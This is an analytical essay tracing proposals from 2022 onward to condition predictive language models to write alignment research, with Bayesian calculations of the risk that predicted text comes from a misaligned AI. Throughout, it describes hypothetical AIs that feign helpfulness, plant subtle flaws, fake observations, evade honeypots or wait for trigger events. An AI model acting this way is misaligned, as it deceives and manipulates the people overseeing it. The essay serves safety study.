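One entrant proposed limiting the AI's influence by asking only whether the predicted probability of some message is above a threshold, and never reading a sampled message. Say there is a 1% chance of a misaligned AI within a month, and people want to know whether a line of research will pay off by then. They ask whether the chance of a "yes" message is above 20%. The AI controls only its own 1% of the probability, so it can shift the total by at most about one percentage point. If the oracle answers that the chance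 is above 20%, then the chance in the worlds without the AI is still more than 19%. If people sampled a message instead, there would be a 1% chance that the AI had written all of it. The method works only for questions that people can reduce to a few such comparisons, which excludes most of the uses that made the message from next week attractive.

Armstrong thought the best solution would be to ensure that no misaligned AI ever arises, though people wanted oracles partly to help with that. cousin_it concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers. Wei Dai found this too absolute, because such an oracle might still be the best option available, depending on how likely the various dangers were.

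## How the worry was carried over to language models, 2022 to 2023

By 2022, language models could write the long answers that cousin_it thought nobody should ask an oracle for. Evan Hubinger had asked other researchers to imagine a language model that models the world well under any condition a user supplies. A prompt makes this model write as a helpful researcher called Alice, and Hubinger asked whether the user could find out, by changing the prompt, if Alice was only pretending to be helpful. Jermyn (2022) tried to answer this in *Conditioning Generative Models*, and a commenter applied Christiano's argument about ideal predictors to the proposal.

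### Three versions of Alice

In Jermyn's basic prompt, Alice introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher, says she would like to help, and starts an interview in which the model writes her answers. If she then does well on a set of alignment research tasks, the text would fit three different characters. Aligned Alice is as capable and helpful as she claims. Confused Alice is an overconfident human who happened to succeed. Deceptive Alice wants to turn the world into paperclips and pretends to help until she can.

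Confused Alice is the easiest to rule out. The user can add 132 theorems with Alice's proofs to the prompt, which makes it very likely that she can reason mathematically. But if the user has to supply the proofs, they only show that she is as good as the best humans. In the next prompt, Jermyn therefore says that she has solved 47 open problems and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. The user hasn't seen these solutions, so Alice might have taken over the world and faked the confirmations. Jermyn suggests asking her for some of the proofs and checking them in the real world. That would settle whether she is able to solve the problems, but it would give no information about her goals.

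To expose Deceptive Alice, Jermyn proposed *honeypots*, conditions that offer a misaligned AI an easy way to take power. In one, humanity has built an automatic system that hands all military hardware and factories to any AI that passes a very difficult test. The handover would do humanity great harm, so an aligned Alice would not want to trigger it, but a misaligned Alice would gain by coming forward. To learn whether Alice has taken over, the user then asks the model what people in that world observe.

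Alice might find such an offer suspicious and have a policy of refusing anything that looks like a test. If she refused every opportunity to gain at people's expense, though, she would be safe in practice. So Jermyn made the bait more believable. In a second version, only the leaders of one desperate country surrender, in return for help in destroying another. A third version stipulates only that some opportunities in the world would benefit the AI and harm people, and defines benefit and harm with long lists. It describes no scene, so the model fills in whatever details are most probable, which leaves Alice less to be suspicious of.

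All of this fails if Alice is subtle. She could steer human culture so gently that, over a million years, people come to make paperclips and believe it was their own choice. They would see nothing that looked like a takeover, and Jermyn called this the core problem. Looking more closely is also risky, because the user would have to read a lot of a skilled manipulator's output. Another Alice might wait for a rare date or news event before acting. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* adds an agent that cares only about the world outside the simulation. Such an agent would ignore bait inside the simulation and behave perfectly until somebody asked it for something with real consequences, such as an AI design. Honeypots can therefore expose an AI that grabs power openly, but an AI that passes them may still be misaligned.

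### Two thousand years of research

Jermyn's other proposal, *Patient Research*, has the model predict ordinary human researchers who have had a very long time to work, rather than a superhuman Alice. In the prompt, humanity bans machine learning research in the year 2000. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors, about as many as a home computer's processor had in the late 1970s, become controlled substances. Computers run only officially approved software, and humanity spends 2% of its income on alignment. These arrangements last two thousand years. Some people break the ban, but nobody builds an AI that reaches human level at any tested skill. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook with proofs that its methods work, and others spend another century checking it. The prompt stops where the textbook starts, so the model has to write it.

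Jermyn knew that this world was improbable, because nobody knows how to describe a probable world in such detail. If two thousand years were not enough to solve alignment, the most likely world that fits the prompt might be one where somebody did build an AI, or where the researchers were mistaken. Jermyn proposed having the model write several textbooks from slightly different histories, then comparing them and running their proofs through a trustworthy checker. This should catch mistakes that vary between histories, but it would be less effective against a deceptive AI that appeared in most of the histories and had a reason to put the same flaw in every book.

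One reader doubted that any model could simulate thousands of years of history. If the story only sets the mood, the reader added, it is no safer than asking directly for the textbook. Jermyn replied that the model need not simulate the history in detail, only predict what people would observe. A direct question would not guarantee a true answer either, since the model only predicts what comes next.

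### An objection about the prior

A reader called james.lucassen pointed out that the researchers in the story would probably want to use predictive models too. Jermyn guessed that a world without them would have a powerful religion that distrusts computers, which would look odd but wouldn't stop anybody from studying alignment. Lucassen was nervous about this because "the solomonoff prior is malign". He thought the most likely world without such models was one where a deceptive AI had taken over a couple of years earlier and was now putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that people in our world would simulate it and let it copy itself over.

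Jermyn answered that Solomonoff's prior was irrelevant because a language model gets its prior from its training data. Jermyn asked why such a model would prefer short descriptions to things that are likely in the world, and why a deceptive AI was a better explanation than humans who happened to do something strange.

Jermyn was right on the most important point about the prior. The agents in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* need a prior that ignores running time, and a language model doesn't have one. It is less clear that a learned prior has no preference for simplicity. According to *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, simple functions correspond to many more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones, much as a short program has many longer equivalents. Training would then tend to find simple functions first. A common doubt about this account is that training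 moves through the possible settings in small steps rather than sampling from all of them. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2025) links simplicity to the training objective by showing that learning to predict the next token is equivalent to a method of compressing data. But a mild preference for simple patterns is very different from giving weight to a program that simulates another universe.

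Lucassen's comment also contained a version of the objection that needs only Bayes' rule, so the objection doesn't depend on any of this. We assume that our world is currently safe. If a future is very unlikely to follow from the present as we understand it, then more of that future's total probability comes from other possible presents, including ones where an AI is already in control. Conditioning on that future therefore moves the prediction towards those presents.

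Conditioning on an unlikely event favors any hypothesis that predicts the event well, however the predictor got its prior. In a small example Lucassen gave later, a helpful event has a one in four chance of happening anyway, and a manipulative AI is assumed to arrange it every time. Conditioning on the event therefore multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI, relative to the ordinary explanation, by four. The less likely humans are to do what the prompt describes, the larger the multiplier.

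That assumption answers Jermyn's question, but it is also the weakest part of the argument. Humans who do something strange could do a great many other strange things instead, so they are unlikely to do the particular one in the prompt, while an AI that wants to match the prompt is likely to do it. But the AI needs a reason to want that. For Patient Research, it would have to stage two thousand years of abstinence from computing for the sake of a reader in another world, which requires the kind of reasoning that Wei Dai had questioned in the oracle case. It's easier to find a motive for a fake solution to alignment. An AI could publish one to fool the people around it into trusting it or building its successor, and a predictor would copy the flawed text even if the AI had never thought about predictors.

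### Two ways into a manipulated world

In a follow-up post in July 2022, which thanks Lucassen among others, Jermyn stopped assuming that the model was perfect. A real model might not correctly infer what follows from a past that contradicts its training data. For example, if a user conditions on events that should have prevented the industrial revolution, the model might still include airplanes because they appear so often in the training data. Jermyn therefore allowed only conditions about the time after the training data ends, which rules out conditioning on a ban that began in 2000.

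The main danger in the post is accidentally asking for a future that contains a deceptive AI. The AI might pose as a human who does excellent alignment research and hide a subtle flaw in the work that lets it take over once people use it. This can happen when a user asks about a distant date, because there is a decent chance that such an AI exists fifty years from now. It can also happen with a date only a year away if the user conditions on an apparently perfect solution to alignment. Humans are so unlikely to find one by then that a serious explanation is that a deceptive AI took over and faked the solution.

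Asking the model to predict a nearer date reduces the chance that a misaligned AI exists by then, but also makes an impressive result by that date less likely to come from humans. Jermyn started with a modest request for the next five years of the Alignment Forum, with no other condition. Users could also ask for a note from 2027 in which Paul Christiano explains what researchers wish they had worked on five years before. Jermyn argued that they could not safely tell the model that the five years of research already existed today and then ask for five more. A large body of future research that suddenly appears in the present almost guarantees that a powerful AI was involved.

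The religion that distrusts computers appears again in this post, but only as a later step. Jermyn now wanted users to condition first on ordinary events that delay AI, and then to steer civilization in small steps towards not wanting AI. The reason, which comes close to conceding Lucassen's point, is that in the reverse order a deceptive AI would be the most likely cause of all the unlikely changes in people's values.

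### An author who has never existed

Hubinger and colleagues set out the worry most fully in 2023. In their example, a model is asked to predict a full solution to alignment that appears one year from now. A good predictor has to weigh improbable explanations for it against each other, and may conclude that a deceptive AI wrote the solution to manipulate whoever is querying the model. The worry holds even if only some misaligned AIs would do this, as long as the predictor takes them into account. The AI could do this easily, since it would only have to publish work that would have the desired effect on people who read a prediction of it.

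"Conditioning Predictive Models" argues that a language model can predict the output of a misaligned superintelligent AI even if its training data contains no examples of one. The model can't be certain that no superintelligent AI contributed to its data or will contribute to later data, so it assigns this a small probability. A condition that humans would rarely meet raises that probability. Models should therefore start predicting the output of misaligned superintelligent AIs before any exist.

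This is sound as a claim about what a good reasoner would infer. People reason about things that have never existed, and the internet has many novels and papers about such AIs. Hubinger and colleagues overstate it when they write that conditioning should always raise the probability, because that is true only of conditions that an AI would be more likely than humans to bring about. It is also uncertain whether training gives a real network a usable estimate for something that explains none of its training documents. Even if it does, the model has only human guesses about how such an AI would write, so its imitation might be dangerous or might only resemble a science fiction villain.

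Hubinger and colleagues also argue that the predictor does not have to be superhuman to be dangerous. They compare it to a human alignment researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust this person's advice, and hundreds of such people might threaten humanity's survival. The comparison is a good reason not to trust the output but a weaker reason to expect catastrophe, because an imitation can only be as cunning as the imitator. A model with ordinary human ability might hide a flaw in a long technical argument, as human programmers have hidden flaws in software, but it could not devise a manipulation that only a superintelligence would think of. Both the danger and the usefulness of the predictor grow with its ability.

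### Excellent work and its likely author

Hubinger and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as AI improved. AI would write more of the internet, so any given text would be more likely to have an AI author. One GPT-3.5 model had already credited its own article to "an AI writer". Very good work would also increasingly suggest an AI author. In their chess example, a very strong game suggests human players in 1990 but a computer in 2022.

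By late 2026 the same reasoning applied well beyond chess. AI systems had produced proofs for famous mathematical problems and were writing much of the code at the leading AI companies.

A predictor trained on text from late 2026 should therefore attribute a brilliant new proof to an AI, or to a person working with one, unless the condition suggests otherwise. Jermyn's 47 solved problems would no longer suggest an exceptional human researcher. They would still rule out Confused Alice, but they would leave the user with an AI whose goals are unknown. A model whose data ended in 2022 would have much less reason to attribute the proofs to an AI, so the date of the training data matters as well as the date in the prompt.

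An AI author isn't necessarily misaligned. Companies train AI systems to be helpful, and a computer can check a formal proof regardless of who wrote it. So a predictor that attributes a proof to such an AI may continue it with good mathematics. The argument also requires the predictor to think that the AI behind the text is likely to be deceptive. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues could treat "human or AI?" as nearly the same question as "safe or unsafe?", but by 2026 these had become separate questions. This is less reassuring for alignment research than for mathematics, because no computer can check whether an alignment textbook's advice is sound.

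### Safe only if the future was already safe

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predicting a future is safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in it, but people then have less need of the help. If such AIs are likely, people need help badly, but the prediction will probably come from one of them. Unless users find a way around this, the method does nothing to reduce the overall danger.

A simple calculation bears them out, on an assumption that they mostly adopt themselves, which is that reading a misaligned superintelligence's predicted words is always fatal. Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer comes from such an AI, and *r* the risk of an AI catastrophe that remains after people have used a good answer:

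total risk = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Suppose the risk without any prediction is 10%, and people ask for one forecast of the same future with no special condition. If the predictor is accurate, *p* is also 10%, so the total risk can't fall below 10%, even if a good answer removes all the rest.

People can do better by asking about a nearer date, as Jermyn proposed. If *p* is only 2% for a forecast five years ahead, the total drops below 10% once the research brings *r* below about 8%. The assumption may also be too pessimistic. If people spotted or resisted half of the manipulated answers, the 10% forecast would be worth reading once *r* fell below about 5%. The claim that it "does nothing" is therefore right for a plain forecast of the whole dangerous period but too strong for a shorter one, and it depends on how well people can resist manipulation.

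These figures are for forecasts with no unusual condition. The risk is small for a near date, but asking for a full solution to alignment by next year increases it, because humans would almost never produce one in that time.

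## How unlikely a condition can be before the answer becomes unsafe

The risk added by an unusual condition depends mainly on how improbable the condition is and how likely the predictor thinks it is that a misaligned AI already exists. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub, 2022) presents a calculation based on these two factors. james.lucassen is the reader who objected to Jermyn's Patient Research, and evhub is Evan Hubinger.

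### The chance of a natural answer

The calculation assumes a very capable predictor that has no aim except to predict well. It leaves out the possibility that somebody might be simulating the whole world, and it assumes that people in the predicted world don't read the output of any copy of the predictor there.

The assumptions about the misaligned AI are harsher. There is some chance that one already exists in secret. It knows that people in other possible worlds run predictions, and it wants to influence them. It can work out which condition they will use and make its own world meet that condition with a probability of about 1. Its text is so manipulative that people lose if they read a single answer from a manipulated world. The people asking assume that their own world is natural, since otherwise they have already lost.

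Let *n* be the probability that the predicted world is natural before the predictor gets the condition, and *c* the probability that the condition comes true in a natural world. The condition then comes true naturally with probability *n* × *c*, and through manipulation with probability (1 − *n*) × 1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the answer comes from a natural world is the first as a share of both:

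P(natural | condition) = *nc* / (*nc* + 1 − *n*)

Suppose *n* is 0.99. If a condition comes true naturally one time in ten, the chance of a natural answer is 91%. If it comes true naturally one time in a hundred, the chance is about 50%, and at one in a thousand it is about 9%.

The formula can also help decide whether to carry out a plan or ask a predictor for its result. If a plan has a 1% chance of success, people who try it succeed 1% of the time. If they instead ask a predictor with *n* = 0.99 what the world looks like after the plan has succeeded, they get a natural answer about half the time, because the condition removes all the worlds where the plan fails. Predicting is better whenever the plan's chance of success, *c*, is below 2 − 1/*n*. At *n* = 0.99 that covers nearly every plan, at 0.6 it covers only plans with less than a one in three chance, and at 0.5 or below it covers none.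 james.lucassen and evhub thought that people in 2022 should probably be predicting, unless their plan was very good or the training data was recent enough to push *n* below one half.

This comparison makes prediction look better than it is, because it assumes that a natural answer always solves the problem. Prediction also produces only text. Predicting a plan can therefore help even if the plan, when carried out, would produce a written solution too late for anyone to use, but it helps little if the plan's benefit is a new law or a trained generation of researchers.

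### When to refuse a condition

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* also gives a rule for when a condition is too unlikely to be worth using, whatever the benefit. Before the condition, the odds of manipulation are (1 − *n*)/*n*. The condition multiplies them by 1/*c*, so the odds in favor of a natural answer are *c* divided by the original odds of manipulation. They have to be better than the odds of succeeding in some other way, which gives:

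*c* must be greater than odds(manipulative AI) × odds(success by other means)

Suppose the chance of manipulation is 1%, or odds of 1/99, and people have a 20% chance of solving alignment without the predictor, or odds of 1/4. They should then refuse any condition less likely than 1/99 × 1/4, or about 0.25%. If their chance without the predictor is 80%, the odds are 4 and the limit rises to about 4%.

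This is the least cautious limit anyone could defend, because at that point even a guaranteed solution would only offset the risk. If a natural answer solves the problem half the time, and people otherwise fall back on their 20% chance, the limit doubles to about 0.5%. james.lucassen and evhub didn't expect anyone to need to go near the limit, and thought doing so would take extraordinary confidence in their forecasts.

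The rule also implies that people should eventually stop asking the model for predictions. Each useful answer improves their chances of a good outcome without further predictions, so the minimum probability they should require of a condition keeps rising until no helpful condition meets it.

The rule permits more risk when the alternatives are worse. In an example from the post, people expect to need 35 years to solve alignment but expect advanced AI in 25, with a standard deviation of five years for each. If the two dates are independent, they solve alignment first about 8% of the time. Predictions that saved ten years would raise this to 50%, so in this example they would be worth using unless the chance of a manipulated answer was above about 84%. Somebody who is pessimistic about the alternatives will therefore accept conditions that an optimist would refuse, although a manipulated answer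 would harm them both.

### A plan with two steps

james.lucassen and evhub tested whether it is sensible to do the easy part of a plan in reality and use the predictor only for the hard part. Their example plan has a first step that succeeds with probability 0.9 and a second that succeeds independently with probability 0.1. If *x* and *y* are these two probabilities and *n* = 0.9, the five possible strategies compare as follows.

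| Strategy | Chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict both steps together | *nxy* / (*nxy* + 1 − *n*) | 0.45 |
| Do the easy step, predict the hard one | *x* × *ny* / (*ny* + 1 − *n*) | 0.43 |
| Predict each step separately | *nx* / (*nx* + 1 − *n*) × *ny* / (*ny* + 1 − *n*) | 0.42 |
| Predict the easy step, do the hard one | *nx* / (*nx* + 1 − *n*) × *y* | 0.09 |
| Do both steps in reality | *xy* | 0.09 |

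Predicting both steps together always gives a better chance of success than predicting the hard step and doing the easy one. The numerator is the same either way, but conditioning on both steps makes the denominator smaller, because it excludes the cases where the easy step fails. People who do that step themselves lose in those cases.

Separate predictions are better when both steps are unlikely. If each step has a one in ten chance, predicting them together means using a condition with a one in a hundred chance, and the answer is natural only 8% of the time. Two separate predictions each use a condition with a one in ten chance, and both answers are natural 22% of the time. Separate predictions are better whenever the chances of the two steps, *x* and *y*, add up to less than 2 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.89 here. If both steps are nearly certain, people should just carry out the plan.

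### Why vague conditions are better

Each added detail makes a condition less likely to come true naturally, but under these assumptions the misaligned AI matches it anyway. Say there is a 5% chance that the major powers agree to slow down AI, and a 0.1% chance that they do so in Geneva in March with twelve particular signatories. With *n* = 0.99, the first condition gives a natural answer 83% of the time and the second only 9%, and the extra details don't help alignment research. james.lucassen and evhub write, "Specificity is your friend in planning, your enemy in execution." People need the details to estimate how likely a plan is to work, but the prompt should use the broadest condition that still gives them what they want.

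Hindsight might also help people find conditions that are useful without being very unlikely. Suppose researchers spent five years on an approach that failed and now know that a rival approach would have worked. If they chose between the two almost by chance, a predictor trained on data from before the choice should assign a fairly high probability to their choosing the rival approach. The condition may still be somewhat unlikely, because researchers at the time might not have had the insight that makes that approach attractive.

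### The probability floor

Users can limit their questions to the near future or condition on events that delay AI, but neither rules out a misaligned AI that the predictor thinks may already exist. Hubinger and colleagues call the probability of such an AI a floor. If the AI can fake any observation, no condition about the future can lower the chance of a manipulated answer below this floor. A condition less likely than the floor is better explained by the AI than by ordinary events. In the formula, the two explanations are equally likely when *c* = (1 − *n*)/*n*, which is about 1% for *n* = 0.99.

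The risk of a manipulated answer rises gradually as a condition's probability falls toward the floor. A condition ten times as likely as the floor still carries a 9% risk. To keep the risk below 2% when the floor is 1%, the condition must have about a 50% chance of coming true naturally, which rules out almost anything that would speed up research by much.

The relevant probabilities are the predictor's estimates, which may differ from the user's. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks a nuclear war is fairly likely and conditions on one because it would delay AI. If the predictor models international politics better and assigns such a war an extremely low probability, the condition may fall below the floor without the user noticing. Users could first ask the predictor for the probabilities of various future events, but this is much harder for events in an alternative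 present. The floor may also rise over time, since the predictor is uncertain about what other AI companies have built in secret. The probability that the predictor is in a simulation would set another floor of the same kind.

A later date can be safer than a nearer one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a misaligned AI exists today and a 2% chance that one appears in each later year. Suppose also that people have a 2% chance of making some breakthrough within a year and a 10% chance within five. If the user conditions on the breakthrough and every misaligned AI would fake it, the chance that the answer comes from people rather than a misaligned AI is about 39% for the one-year date and 46% for the five-year date.

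### Feeding answers back in

In *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, Jermyn warned against presenting predicted research as if it already existed and then asking for more. Hubinger and colleagues explained why this fails. Each round requires more research to have appeared improbably, while the probability that an AI already exists and faked everything stays at a fixed floor, so fakery eventually becomes the better explanation.

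Suppose each round multiplies the probability of the condition by one fifth, which is generous for research that appears from nowhere. With *n* = 0.99, the chance of a natural answer is 95% after one round, 80% after two, 44% after three and 14% after four. Hubinger and colleagues note that this can't continue forever, because the predictor will eventually conclude, correctly, that the research came from a predictor like itself. They don't find this reassuring, because the predictor may not think the most likely such system is aligned.

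A language model writes one token at a time and treats the earlier tokens as given. This doesn't change the odds of manipulation on average, because when a predictor samples from its own probabilities, unlikely continuations come up as rarely as their probabilities imply. The odds rise when someone takes text that the predictor assigned to 2031 and presents it as a document from 2026. A person can still read an answer and use it to think of a better question, but Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the limit on how unlikely a condition can be rules out most schemes in which a model splits up a problem and passes partial answers back to itself.

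### Many runs

One proposed alternative is to run many separate predictions, each with a mild condition, and combine the results. This can be much safer than one extreme request. With *n* = 0.99, a single condition that has a one in a hundred chance of coming true gives a manipulated answer half the time. If ten runs each use a condition that comes true half the time, each run has about a 2% risk of manipulation, and the chance that at least one is manipulated is about 18%. But this only works for research that people can divide into parts and do in parallel.

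If each run independently has a probability *p* of producing a manipulated answer, the first manipulated answer comes after about 1/*p* runs on average. With *p* = 1%, that is 100 runs, and the chance of at least one manipulated answer in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The risks of separate runs may not be independent from the user's point of view. A predictor might assign a probability near 0 or 1 to the existence of misaligned AIs, while the user doesn't know which. If there is a 1% chance that the predictor always gives manipulated answers and a 99% chance that it never does, the total risk is 1% whether the user runs it once or a thousand times. In an intermediate case, there is a 90% chance that the risk per run is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 9.1%. The average risk for a single run is again 1%, but the risk over 100 runs is about 19%, compared with 63% if the runs were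 independent.

This correlation helps the user, so a misaligned AI has a reason to reduce it. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests that it could do so by keeping its traces off the internet. The predictor would then be less certain either way, and each run would be more like an independent draw, even if the average probability of manipulation stayed the same. A majority vote over similar runs would reduce the harm from a few manipulated answers, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that this is useless if a single such answer is catastrophic, for example because the predicted AI tries to hack the computers running the model.

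Nobody knows how to measure *p*, though researchers have methods for estimating how often a model does something rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts, for example, how likely a model is to choose a misaligned answer to a set of questions under some untested instruction. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates the probability of a rare output for a fixed prompt without examples of that output. Both methods need somebody to define the output in advance, which is hard to do for manipulation because a successful attempt would read like good research.

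### An AI that can't always meet the condition

All the figures so far assume that the misaligned AI meets the condition with probability 1. Jermyn, rereading the post, was struck by how much depended on this. If the AI meets the condition only with probability *q*, the formula becomes:

P(natural | condition) = *nc* / (*nc* + (1 − *n*)*q*)

The floor becomes *q*(1 − *n*)/*n*, so it falls in proportion to *q*, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. With *n* = 0.99 and a condition with a probability of one in a thousand, the chance of a natural answer is 9% if *q* is 1, about 50% if *q* is 0.1, and 91% if *q* is 0.01. If *q* is smaller than *c*, the condition makes manipulation less likely.

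Jermyn suggested lowering *q* by having the user pick at random from ten equally good conditions. The AI can't do better than guess which one, so *q* is at most 0.1. Lucassen replied with an example of four helpful, mutually exclusive events. If each has a probability of 1/4, an AI that guesses also brings about the chosen one with probability 1/4, so the odds of manipulation don't change. But one of the four events would then have happened without any condition. If each has a probability of 1/8, the odds of manipulation double, just as they do if the user conditions on "one of these four events", which has a probability of 1/2. Random choice is therefore no better than a vaguer condition, at least in this example. Lucassen wanted a proof before giving up on the idea.

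The same example shows that the case against adding details depends on *q*. A detail that the AI has no way to anticipate, such as the color of a book's cover, makes the natural and manipulated explanations less likely by the same factor, so the odds between them don't change. Details raise the odds of manipulation when the AI can foresee them or has its own reasons to bring them about.

So *q* depends on whether the AI has a motive to meet the condition. It is probably small for the two thousand years of Patient Research and larger for an apparent solution to alignment, which the AI could fake. Unfortunately, alignment researchers most want to use the second condition.

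The assumption that *q* is 1 is best read as a worst case. Let *b* be the probability of a manipulated answer with no condition, and let *C* be the probability of the condition across all worlds, manipulated or not. Whatever the AI is able to do, the probability of a manipulated answer under the condition can't be greater than *b*/*C*, because the manipulated worlds that meet the condition are only some of the manipulated worlds. The risk equals *b*/*C* when *q* is 1. If *b* is 1% and *C* is 10%, the risk is at most 10%.

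*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), also by Jermyn, describes the same trade-off for a system that draws many answers from a trusted model and keeps one of the best. An answer from the top 1% of draws can be up to 100 times as likely to be dangerous as an ordinary one, so the guarantee weakens as the answers improve. A commenter thought this mattered less than whether the trusted model was safe to begin with, which in these terms makes *b* the main concern.

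### Fiction, hoaxes and wrong labels

The formula includes only two explanations for a condition and leaves out fiction, jokes, prompts and wrong dates. Each of these has some probability, and for a very strange document they may together account for nearly all of it.

Suppose a user conditions a model on the existence of a textbook that solves alignment. Out of 100,000 imagined worlds, a real textbook appears in 99, a misaligned AI publishes a manipulated one in 100, and a novelist or prankster writes a fictional one in 1,000. The user gets fiction 83% of the time, and a real or a manipulated textbook about 8% of the time each. Now the user adds newspaper reports and signed endorsements, which rule out 99% of the fiction but none of the real or manipulated textbooks. Fiction drops to about 5%, and the chance of a manipulated textbook rises to 48%. Real and manipulated textbooks were about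 equally likely before the user added these details, but this was harder to notice because most of the outputs were fiction.

Harmless explanations therefore make the predictor safer only by making it less useful. They also limit the earlier advice to keep conditions vague, because a user who never rules out fiction will mostly get fiction. The user can rule out fiction while excluding few real textbooks by adding details that a real textbook would almost certainly have anyway, such as still being online a week after it came out.

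Hubinger and colleagues also mention that, given an astonishing result in the present, the predictor might infer a world where alignment research started earlier and is further along. That is a natural explanation too, so it should count towards *c*, and it would limit how strange the predicted worlds can get.

Today's models probably don't weigh these explanations as carefully as the formula requires. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that leading models, when asked, identified invented news articles as fabricated, but also called nearly half the genuine ones fabricated. The models' forecasts followed the invented articles anyway. Such a model might simply accept an unlikely condition as true, and the formula would then be little help in predicting its answer.

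## Prompts proposed to keep misaligned AIs out of the predicted world

The proposals of 2022 and 2023 assume that the predictor weighs the possible explanations for a condition. They try to make a human author more likely than a misaligned AI without using a condition so improbable that it reaches the probability floor. james.lucassen and evhub describe how to build such a prompt. For a world in which governments cooperate on alignment, the user writes the press statements, news articles and research papers that would be on the internet in such a world. The user ends the prompt with a paper title, such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030", and the model writes the paper.

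Treutlein's *Training goals for large language models* (2022) discussed similar uses of a predictor. A reader objected that the model would imitate people in its training data who pretend to write from the future. Treutlein agreed that prompting alone would probably not produce a textbook from the future, and suggested training a model to treat some of its input as real observations. The proposals below need a model that does this.

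### Worlds that build AI more slowly

Some prompts describe events that delay advanced AI and so give the predicted researchers more time. A mild example is a news report that the United States has banned the export of AI chip designs. American companies design most of these chips but have them made abroad, so a ban would set production back a few years while factories were built at home. Hubinger and colleagues list more severe events, such as a natural disaster that destroys chip factories or a catastrophic solar flare. The most extreme is a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to keep working for a long time. The user describes the war only to get the model to predict the papers those researchers would write.

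The event that would remove the most risk may be a bad choice for the prompt, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the predictor gives a 1% chance that a misaligned AI already exists and a 2% chance that one appears in each later year. A plain ten-year forecast then has a 19% chance of describing a world with such an AI. Suppose also that the export ban has a 20% chance of happening and removes five years of risk, and that an AI that already exists would always fake the event in the prompt. Conditioning on reports of the ban lowers the figure to 14%. Conditioning on reports of a nuclear war that would remove all the later risk, but has only a 1% chance of happening, raises it to 50%, because a hidden AI that fakes the reports is as likely as a real war.

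The result for the war condition depends on the AI's motives. An AI has little reason to start a war that could destroy its hardware, though it might find it easy to fake news of one. If reports of a war were no more likely with a hidden AI than without one, the figure would be 1%, and the war would be the best of these conditions.

The user can also ask for a forecast of a nearer date, such as next year's Alignment Forum. The main weakness is that a great result is unlikely within a year. Hubinger and colleagues think forecasts of a few days to a week might still be useful for persuasion. The user would test many arguments on the predictor to find ones that would get other companies to slow down. Hubinger and colleagues call this quite risky, partly because the method would also find convincing arguments for false claims.

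Another proposal is to ask the model what the world will look like after a company releases a new AI, and to trust the answer only if it is bad. A prediction that the world looks fine is weak evidence that the AI is safe, because the AI may control what the cameras show, but a prediction of visible disaster is a good reason not to release it.

### Asking about a different past

A misaligned AI is less likely to have existed in secret in 2015 than today, so asking about the past lowers the minimum probability that the predicted world contains one. Predictions about the past also can't influence the events they describe. One way to ask about the past is to train the model only on old data. The other is to keep the newer data and use a prompt that contradicts it. For example, a model whose data runs to 2022 could be given reports of a nuclear war in 2020. The second method would let users rule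 out AI early and then predict a very long stretch of research.

The model has seen thousands of pages from 2021 that mention no war, so it may not accept the past described in the prompt. It could instead conclude that the reports of war are fiction or that an AI has falsified the record. Hubinger and colleagues add that even a model trained only on old data has one piece of later information, its own existence. It might treat this as a fixed fact and predict only histories in which somebody builds it.

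Forecasting researchers have since tested an easier task for prompts, making a model ignore knowledge from after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions from forecasting tournaments. The models did much better on questions whose answers were in their training data than on questions settled later. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of this gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, probably because the training data contains so much about elections and wars.

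Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the others. But almost 99% of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, so a user who read it would have thought the instruction had worked.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that prompts worked better when they had the model first state its cutoff date and then recall relevant facts with their years. Their hardest questions were about outcomes that a later event had affected indirectly. Three models answered 39% to 62% of these correctly with a simple instruction, and 59% to 71% with the best prompts. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its score from 51% to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up the later events.

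The tests used post-trained models, and base models may behave differently. But the tests only required a model to ignore some events. A prompt about a different 2020 also requires it to replace those events and work out decades of consequences, so the results are a bad sign for this proposal.

### Worlds with safer AIs

A user who can't exclude AIs from the predicted world might still influence what kind it contains. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on news that all the major AI companies have adopted a method the user trusts, such as building AI by copying human brains in software. If the predictor then attributes a brilliant paper to an AI, that AI is more likely to be safe.

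The user has to know which method to name in the prompt, and anyone who knows that could simply use the method. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a prompt can also describe conditions that are hard to arrange in reality, such as close cooperation between rival companies or much more thorough testing. It can even describe a world where an unspecified technique has succeeded.

How much such a report helps depends on the probability the predictor already assigns to the technique working. Suppose developers would announce success 90% of the time if the technique worked and 10% of the time if it didn't. If the predictor starts at 30%, the announcement raises the probability to 79%. If it starts at 0.1%, the announcement raises it to only about 1%, and the predictor will mostly predict a world where people are mistaken or an AI has deceived them.

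Hubinger and colleagues thought that, without a good idea of how to align powerful AI, this approach worked better as a backstop than as the main safeguard. The case for using it as a backstop has grown stronger since 2023 because AI now writes so much of the best technical work that a model prompted for excellent research will often predict an AI author, whatever else the prompt says.

### Asking what to ask, and splitting the work

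The user could also ask the model for advice on prompting, perhaps by giving it the title of a paper dated two years in the future, "How to condition predictive models safely". People are more likely to make progress on this narrow question than to solve alignment, so such a paper is less improbable and its predicted author is more likely to be human. The user still needs a reason to trust the model's answer to this first prompt. The predicted researchers might also conclude that no safe method exists, after a careful company has used up its lead over its competitors to build the predictor.

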